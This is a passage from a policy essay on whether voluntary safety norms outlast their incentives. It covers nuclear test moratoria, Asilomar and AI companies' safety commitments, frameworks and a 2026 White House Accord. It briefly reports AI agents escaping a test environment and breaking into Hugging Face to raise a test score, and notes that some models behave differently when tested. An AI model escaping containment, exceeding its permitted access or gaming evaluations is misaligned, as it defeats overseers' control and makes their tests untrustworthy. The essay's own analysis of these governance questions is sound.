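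But hospitals had a reason not to share the records, because sending a patient's file to a competitor makes it easier for the patient to leave. Software companies also had a reason to make sharing difficult, since a hospital that cannot easily move its data is less likely to change supplier. Each would benefit from receiving other organisations' data but would gain little from sending its own. This resembles the version of the audit example in which everyone shares the benefit.

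Healthcare Dive reports that 85 percent of hospitals sent important clinical information to other hospitals in 2015. But a hospital can send files to its partners and still withhold them from rivals. In a survey that Adler-Milstein and Eric Pfeifer published in 2017, half of the leaders of organisations that exchange health data said software companies routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals.

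Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for software companies and data exchanges. The rules began to apply in 2021, twelve years after the original subsidy. A subsidy for AI safety work might similarly lead every developer to build a testing team and keep good incident records, but developers could still refuse to tell competitors about a dangerous fault.

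### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to accept. The association relied on peer pressure and at first had no outside inspectors or real penalties.

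In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions from plants owned by members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than average for their sector were also more likely to join. The public could not easily tell chemical companies apart, so a member that did little still benefited from the industry's better reputation.

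The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two-thirds. The programme could have worked for accidents but not emissions because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while emissions mostly harm other people. However, the studies also used different data and methods.

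Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. The institute sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how it graded plants and discussed the results at private meetings of chief executives. A bad grade was embarrassing and could raise the plant's insurance costs.

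The operators had reason to care about each other's grades because they expected another serious accident to turn the public against every nuclear plant. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh report on its management, and senior executives left.

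Nobody can say how much of the later improvement in nuclear safety was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because every US operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the government tightened its own rules in the same years. Still, the contrast with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program suggests that a shared reputation isn't enough. Chemical companies had one too, but nuclear operators also had regular inspections by people who understood the work and a regulator that could close a plant.

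Frontier AI has no more companies than the nuclear industry, few enough to make peer inspection practical. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and had few secrets to protect from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would probably accept inspectors from an independent body more readily than a rival's engineers.

### A convention that lost its bargain

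AI companies have already weakened one voluntary standard, robots.txt. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that websites use a file with that name to list the pages automated programs should not visit. Programs can ignore the file, but search engines respected it for decades because they needed access to websites, and website owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

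Companies that collect text to train AI models, or to answer questions directly, send websites far fewer visitors than search engines do. Many websites have therefore asked these companies not to collect their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that, in about a year, more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used training dataset had fully restricted use of their text through robots.txt. As a result, AI companies began to give up much more by obeying the file than search engines had.

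Compliance then got worse. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt on its customers' websites rose from 3.3 percent at the end of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about bots that ignore the file, and its customers are not typical of the web. But *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), by researchers at Duke University, also found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and that some kinds of AI crawler rarely checked the file.

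Most requests in TollBit's data still complied, so the convention had weakened but not collapsed. Website owners have also begun to block crawlers instead of relying on it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

Thirty years of compliance did not preserve the convention once the payoffs changed. The same thing happens in the audit example when the cost rises above 10 and the equilibrium disappears. To judge whether a safety norm will last, a regulator should therefore consider whether the practice is becoming more expensive or less beneficial, as well as how long developers have followed it.

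### What if the standard is a bad one?

A standard can also last even when a better one exists. The Southern railways gave up a wider gauge that may have been better than the one they adopted. Gross notes that experts tend to prefer wider gauges for their speed, stability and carrying capacity. Converting still made sense, because connecting to the national network was worth more than a slightly better gauge.

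Economists have debated this danger mainly using the example of the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout won because typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought the machines that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cites US Navy experiments in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

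Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were poorly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists needed weeks of retraining on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than typists who had practised more on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, whatever other offices did. None did, which suggests the gain was small or absent. Their case is the stronger one for keyboards, but this objection is weaker for AI safety tests. Much of the benefit of a better test goes to the public, and the developer may gain little if customers cannot compare its result with competitors' results.

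The ten developers could get stuck in this way. Suppose all of them have the original audit. Someone then invents a better one that also costs 6 but is worth 14, instead of 10, multiplied by the share of competitors that use it. A developer that switches alone goes from earning 4 to losing 6. It gains by switching only if at least four others have already done so:

14 × 4/9 = 6.2, compared with 10 × 5/9 = 5.6 for the old audit.

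If nobody organises the change, the ten developers together earn 40 a year instead of 80. They would need a second temporary measure to replace the result of the first.

AI safety tests are new enough that a lasting standard could realistically lock in ones that become outdated. A test designed for a chatbot may reveal little about a system that works alone for days, and some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If a law required today's tests by name, customers and regulators could come to expect the scores, and developers could end up paying for the tests long after they stopped being informative.

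A vague law can also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could check whether a tanker had a specific piece of equipment much more easily than whether it had kept to a discharge limit. A law on AI audits could specify details that are unlikely to become outdated, such as what access an auditor gets, who may pay the auditor and when the report must appear. It could leave the choice of tests to a technical body that must revise its list every year.

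The railways also found that slightly different standards can be compatible. The South adopted a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the national standard, and trains ran on both without trouble. Similarly, if auditors reported old and new tests side by side for a year or two, an AI developer could adopt the better test and still be compared with its competitors.

Mandatory standards can improve when someone has authority to revise them. Shipping countries accepted separate ballast tanks in the 1970s partly to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which were even more expensive. As Barrett notes, the tanker standard later required double hulls as well.

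## Have temporary moratoria led to lasting restraint?

A slowdown in AI would burden companies more than audits or ballast tank requirements do, because they would have to stop doing something they want to do. The closest precedents are agreed pauses in nuclear testing, genetic engineering and virus research. One pause in nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, but another has lasted since the early 1990s without a treaty in force. The pause in genetic engineering led to rules that still exist, while the pause in virus research led to a weak review system and then to another pause.

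### The test moratorium that collapsed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). As public fear of fallout grew, the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for one year if the Soviets and the British did the same. All three hurried through some last tests that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

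The talks stalled over inspections. Scientists from both sides had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. But small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to accept more than two or three visits a year, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

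Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. Khrushchev replied that he would not test unless the West did. None of the three countries tested for another 20 months, so for a while the pause did outlast its term. (France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.)

On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests. President Kennedy said in a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), that the Soviets had been preparing secretly for months. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet series began and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

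A US intelligence estimate from that September, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian, gives two main reasons for the Soviet decision. Khrushchev wanted to look strong during the crisis over Berlin, and Soviet scientists had increasingly more to gain from testing, especially for missile defence. Any pause in a fast-moving technology has this second problem, because untested ideas accumulate and the first country to resume gains more in the third year than in the first.

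Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also argued that a long pause would weaken the side that observed it, because a free country couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep laboratories on alert in case another country cheated. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued testing underground, where they had failed to agree on inspections.

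### A nine-month halt that has lasted 34 years

On October 2, 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed the law that stopped American nuclear testing. The Independent reported that he signed it against his better judgement because the bill also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. Russia and France had already stopped testing.

The law banned all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 by September 1996, mainly to check new safety features in existing warheads. The sponsors' original text, in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), also required the president to send Congress a plan for a worldwide ban before any of these tests. From October 1996 the United States could not test unless another country did.

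President Clinton never used the 15 tests. In the White House's *Radio Address by the President* (1993), he conceded that the tests would make the weapons somewhat safer and more reliable, but said they would also lead other countries to resume testing. He extended the halt for as long as no other nation tested. China tested three months later. Clinton ordered preparations for a test in 1994 (White House, 1993) but did not hold it. He later extended the halt until a test-ban treaty could enter into force.

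France and China insisted on final nuclear tests before they would accept a test ban, as Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*. They finished testing in 1996, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. It has never entered into force because all 44 named countries must ratify it first. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts nine that have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

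The American law against nuclear testing also stopped applying in 1998, because it allowed tests once another country had tested, and India and Pakistan did so that year. Countries that signed the test-ban treaty still have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, but nobody can enforce it. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

### Why the second halt lasted

The major powers had less to gain from testing in the 1990s than in 1961. The United States had already carried out 1,054 tests, and France and China stopped only when they had the data they wanted. The Cold War had also ended, which reduced the demand for new warheads. Some of the restraint would probably have happened without any law.

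Clinton also found an answer to Kennedy's worry about idle laboratories. From 1993 the government paid weapons scientists to check the arsenal with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The scientists kept their jobs and skills, and the country could still resume nuclear testing within two to three years. No one enforces the moratorium, but the government continues to fund the research programme that supports this readiness. For 2026, the nuclear weapons agency requested $4.2 billion for the programme.

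Detection improved too. The treaty's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not in force, can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the size experts discussed in 1958. The head of the monitoring organisation says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) that this is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb and that the network detected all six North Korean tests.

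Finally, each country expects the others to respond if it tests. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would test if others did. According to the Congressional Research Service, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that the United States would lose if countries resumed testing, because it has more test data and better computers than Russia or China, and new tests would help them catch up.

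Reciprocity can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. When the ten developers share the benefit of every audit, one that secretly drops its own earns 9 a year instead of 4 until the others find out, and nothing after that if they all stop auditing in response. Suppose the industry has the same chance each year of continuing in its current form for another year. If the others find out after one year, keeping the audit is worthwhile when that chance is at least 56 percent. If they need three years, it must be at least 82 percent.

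Developers that carry out this threat also hurt themselves, since each loses 4 a year. Countries may therefore do better to forgive a single lapse. If Clinton had strictly applied his own condition, the halt would have ended when China tested in 1993.

### Testing in 2026

President Trump said in late 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for the network to identify their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) denied the accusation.

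In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that no country was openly breaking the ban in October 2026 and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. On-site inspections could help settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

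The norm is therefore much stronger for explosions that other countries can detect than for smaller ones. Governments have to guess whether their rivals are conducting tests too small to detect, and a mistaken belief that a rival has tested could end the moratorium just as a real test could.

### The genetic engineers' pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg later wrote that everyone observed the pause, although no law required it.

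Conditions for the moratorium were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Scientists also gained little from an experiment unless they published it, and publishing would have revealed a violation. The pause was also short. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

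The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their funding. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again with certified material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and NIH withdrew part of his funding.

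NIH funding doesn't fully explain why the guidelines were followed, because companies that took none of it generally followed them too. Those companies had legal as well as social reasons to comply. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city. Compliance therefore rested on shared expectations among scientists, a funder that could punish them, and the prospect of stricter laws.

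The rules also became easier to follow. In experiments published in 1979, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. This either failed to infect the mice with the virus or infected them far less readily than the virus itself did. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of the 1970s and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments no longer needed federal approval. The local safety committees set up under the guidelines still review such work.

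Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a short pause can produce lasting safety procedures, but weak evidence that scientists will keep giving up valuable research, because within a few years they could do most of the work they had postponed.

### The virus researchers' pause

In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they extended to a year. The experiments then resumed in countries whose governments had set rules for them.

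In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a committee at the health department to review proposals before funding them. The committee received only a handful over the next several years, partly because it depended on the funding agencies to refer them. It could not review privately funded work. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains. When NIH asked why the university had not told it about the experiment beforehand, the university replied that it had paid for the work itself.

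A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They missed the September 2025 deadline.

Virologists never agreed that the experiments should stop. Some thought the work was reckless, while others believed it was needed to prepare for a pandemic. Many complied because their funding had stopped, so they had no reason to hold back once it returned. The genetic engineers, by contrast, had asked for their own pause.

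### Is AI more like 1958 or 1992?

| | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests since 1992 | Recombinant DNA | Virus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to hold back | Three governments | Five governments at first | A few laboratories, later hundreds | 21 projects, then 11 |
| Could others detect a breach? | Not small underground tests | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Usually, on publication | Often only if researchers reported it |
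| Gain from defecting | Large and growing | Small for countries with enough data | Scientific credit, later profit | Scientific credit |
| What the pause left behind | No inspections; a partial ban after the collapse | Monitoring network and simulation programme | Funding rules and safety committees | A review committee with little to review |

Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition because about a dozen companies matter, far fewer than the laboratories that adopted recombinant DNA. These companies do, however, answer to several governments.

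AI development only partly meets the second condition. Outsiders can see a model once it is on sale, and a data centre large enough to train one is hard to hide, but they can't easily tell what the chips inside are computing. A developer can also benefit from a model without releasing it, by using it to do research, whereas a molecular biologist in 1974 had to publish to benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind can make pacing collapse.

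AI resembles nuclear weapons in 1961 in how much a participant could gain by breaking a moratorium. Developers are in the middle of their programmes, and untested ideas would accumulate during a pause. Simulation let weapons scientists do without tests, but AI companies have no comparable substitute for building their next model. A company could still sell its existing models and keep its researchers employed by moving them to safety work.

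Some useful institutions already exist, including outside evaluators such as METR. But no single funder has as much power over AI companies as NIH had over biologists. The nearest equivalents are their chip and data centre suppliers, which would lose sales during a pause.

An AI pause that relied on promises alone would therefore repeat most of the conditions of the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium. Inspections from the first day would remove one of those conditions, but developers would still be increasingly tempted to resume. Keeping the pause short would limit that temptation only if developers came out of it with something they wanted to keep, as the biologists did after seven months.

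## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

A pause would be the hardest promise for AI companies to keep, but they have been making easier ones to governments since 2023. Companies face no fines for breaking these promises, so their record is the most direct evidence of which safety practices last without penalties. They have mostly kept the promises that require little of them or help them sell their products, but several have weakened or withdrawn promises to stop development when it becomes too dangerous.

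### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies made promises including testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, so the commitments were a temporary measure.

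*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 percent. The team settled the rest by discussion.

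The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13.

Companies kept some promises much better than others. All sixteen had reported what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. The average score for marking AI-generated content, such as with watermarks, was 92 percent. Half of the companies got full marks only because they made no image or audio models, but the other eight still averaged 84 percent. Many of those eight follow a common industry standard, and such labels become more useful as more companies' software can read them. Content marking is therefore closer to a coordination problem than most of the other promises.

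The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent is consistent with the individual scores they describe.) Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may be withholding details of how it guards its model weights to avoid helping thieves. But its rivals can't tell whether it kept the promise either, and the White House created no system for checking. Developers have little basis for expecting others to keep a promise if they can't tell whether others are keeping it.

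The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments. But its members are also large developers with more safety staff, and some of the promises hardly apply to companies that don't train advanced models.

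The scores also don't measure how much the companies changed because of their promises. Partly to find this out, Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

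The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework later that year.

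Even so, twelve companies had published frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that more than half of them appeared in 2025. A common deadline probably helped, although the European Union and California were also preparing rules on such frameworks at the time.

Publishing a framework became normal faster than making substantial commitments in one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent. Because at least one company had already promised each of those practices, most of the gap between 18 and 54 percent is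 probably not due to technical obstacles.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent experts grade companies on their conduct as well. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The highest grade for sharing information was a B+. For existential safety, which concerns the control of AI systems that could threaten humanity, the highest grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

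Several companies have also weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research | A threshold at "substantially" more than the historical pace |
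| Anthropic | It would pause alone if its safeguards were not ready | No promise to pause alone |

Anthropic explained its change publicly and at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for theirs. A company may have good reasons to drop a badly worded promise, but the changes to promises about stopping have all weakened or removed them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts behind the July index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause.

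This fits the two versions of the audit example. A company that publishes a framework gets much of the benefit itself, through its reputation with customers and regulators. But if it pauses alone, it bears nearly all the losses, while everyone shares whatever safety results.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards in that case, because it would then be adding little to the danger. It also said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model is equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's newer framework allows it to consider how much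 a release would add to the risk competitors have already created.

The wording of these clauses doesn't establish why the companies wrote them. The most obvious explanation is that they see safeguards as a coordination problem, in which each company prefers to keep its safeguards as long as its rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by dropping its safeguards whatever its rivals did, so it would not need to wait for a rival to go first. But it might still write the same clause to give itself a respectable excuse for a later retreat, or as a threat to keep its rivals careful.

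The clauses probably make companies more willing to sign, because a company risks less by joining if it can leave when others do. The Frontier Model Forum defends flexible thresholds, arguing that fixed ones could disadvantage careful companies.

They also make any norm much more fragile. At a cost of 6, the ten developers' audits survive three lapses. If each developer instead drops its audit as soon as a single rival does, the adoption threshold rises to 100 percent. If each developer also has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year, the norm would last 1.5 years on average instead of 78.

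Relative standards can fail even when every developer complies with them. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each accepts 5 percent more risk than the riskiest model already on sale. Each can truthfully call its increase marginal, but the tenth model is 63 percent riskier than the riskiest model on sale at the start. A clause would protect a careful company with much less danger of this gradual increase if it took effect only when several rivals had abandoned a safeguard and still set an absolute limit.

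### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls on companies to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

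In December the companies agreed on dates. (The December list names Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.) The table shows these dates alongside what Stelling and colleagues found in the signatories' earlier frameworks.

| Part of the accord | Date agreed in December | Earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour and stop them from hacking | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Common but often vague |
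| Internal team to check the controls | December 31, 2026 | No internal audit promised by OpenAI, Meta or Nvidia |
| Outside auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Firm at Anthropic, partial at OpenAI, almost none at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 | Clear at OpenAI, slight at Anthropic, almost none at the others |

To meet these dates, several of the companies would have to do something they had never firmly promised before, so the accord does more than restate their existing policies.

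The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and top AI leaders has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for later laws.

Opinions differ on whether it is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself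 would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. In effect, he is saying that the developers are in the version of the example where everyone shares the benefit of an audit.

The accord has one clear advantage over the 2023 commitments as a way to start an auditing norm. All six companies are supposed to hire an auditor by the same day, so none has to wait for the others, and anyone can check whether they have. Sweden's drivers and the Southern railways also switched together on a fixed date.

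Six companies may be too few, since in the example with ten developers, it takes seven audits to keep the practice going. The real threshold is unknown, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. But Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this accord, and their decisions could matter a lot.

### What would count as a norm in 2027

Hiring an auditor in December is weak evidence of a lasting safety norm, because each company promised the president it would. A second audit late in 2027, after the deadlines have passed and attention has moved elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

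The value of an audit also depends on what it covers and whether its findings are published. Anthropic's earlier promise of outside reviews covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) supports outside reviews on the ground that people often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. A secret audit does little to solve this problem. If the companies publish only the auditors' names, outsiders will know that the audits happened but not whether they were any good.

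As with withdrawn laws, it would also help to see whether developers outside the accord start buying audits, and whether the other five signatories still comply if one misses a deadline.

Fear of a law could produce the same behaviour for a while. The accord mentions future legislation, and some bar owners in Champaign stayed smoke-free because they knew a statewide ban was coming. So even full compliance in 2027 would not prove that the norm could sustain itself. Stronger evidence would be companies keeping their auditors after Congress had rejected an audit law.

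### The proposals for a pause

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. The institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's conditions for a pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

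Taken at face value, this describes a stag hunt, because Anthropic expects it would still pause if its rivals had paused, even though it could race ahead.

A company's statements are weak evidence on this point, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to pause. Anthropic would be more persuasive if it let outside inspectors monitor its training runs before any agreement existed. Its demand for verification suggests that it doesn't fully trust its rivals to share its preferences. Another reason to demand verification is that hidden progress can make pacing collapse in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

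In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, without verification. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

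A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, because the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools". They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

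An incident like this can change a coordination problem because each company may see more danger to itself in racing, and each also learns that its rivals are worried. Learning about rivals' worries may matter more, since a developer that privately favoured a slowdown could now see that its competitors' senior staff had signed the same statement.

But such effects can fade, as Swedish drivers' extra caution did after 1967. Basu reports that on the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

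The break-in also tested a promise that OpenAI had made on its own. Its framework defines a "critical" level of danger at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, though it said it had shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise when the company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

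### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their lead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government agreed on a voluntary framework with the largest AI companies in August 2026 and kept it private, and that smaller developers objected. A pause could preserve the current ranking of companies while it lasted. Safety costs can also weigh more on small companies. If an audit costs every developer the same amount and takes 1 percent of one company's income, it takes 10 percent of the income of a company that earns a tenth as much.

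Even if this suspicion is correct, a slowdown could still be good for the public. A norm that benefits the companies following it is more likely to last without enforcement, as the railway cartel's common gauge did. But the companies then have a reason to choose the practices that hurt newcomers most, whether or not those practices make AI safer. Exempting small developers from the most expensive requirements, unless their models are among the most dangerous, would reduce this problem.

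American competition law reflects the same concern. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing products.

Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger.

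- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, because there is no agreement.
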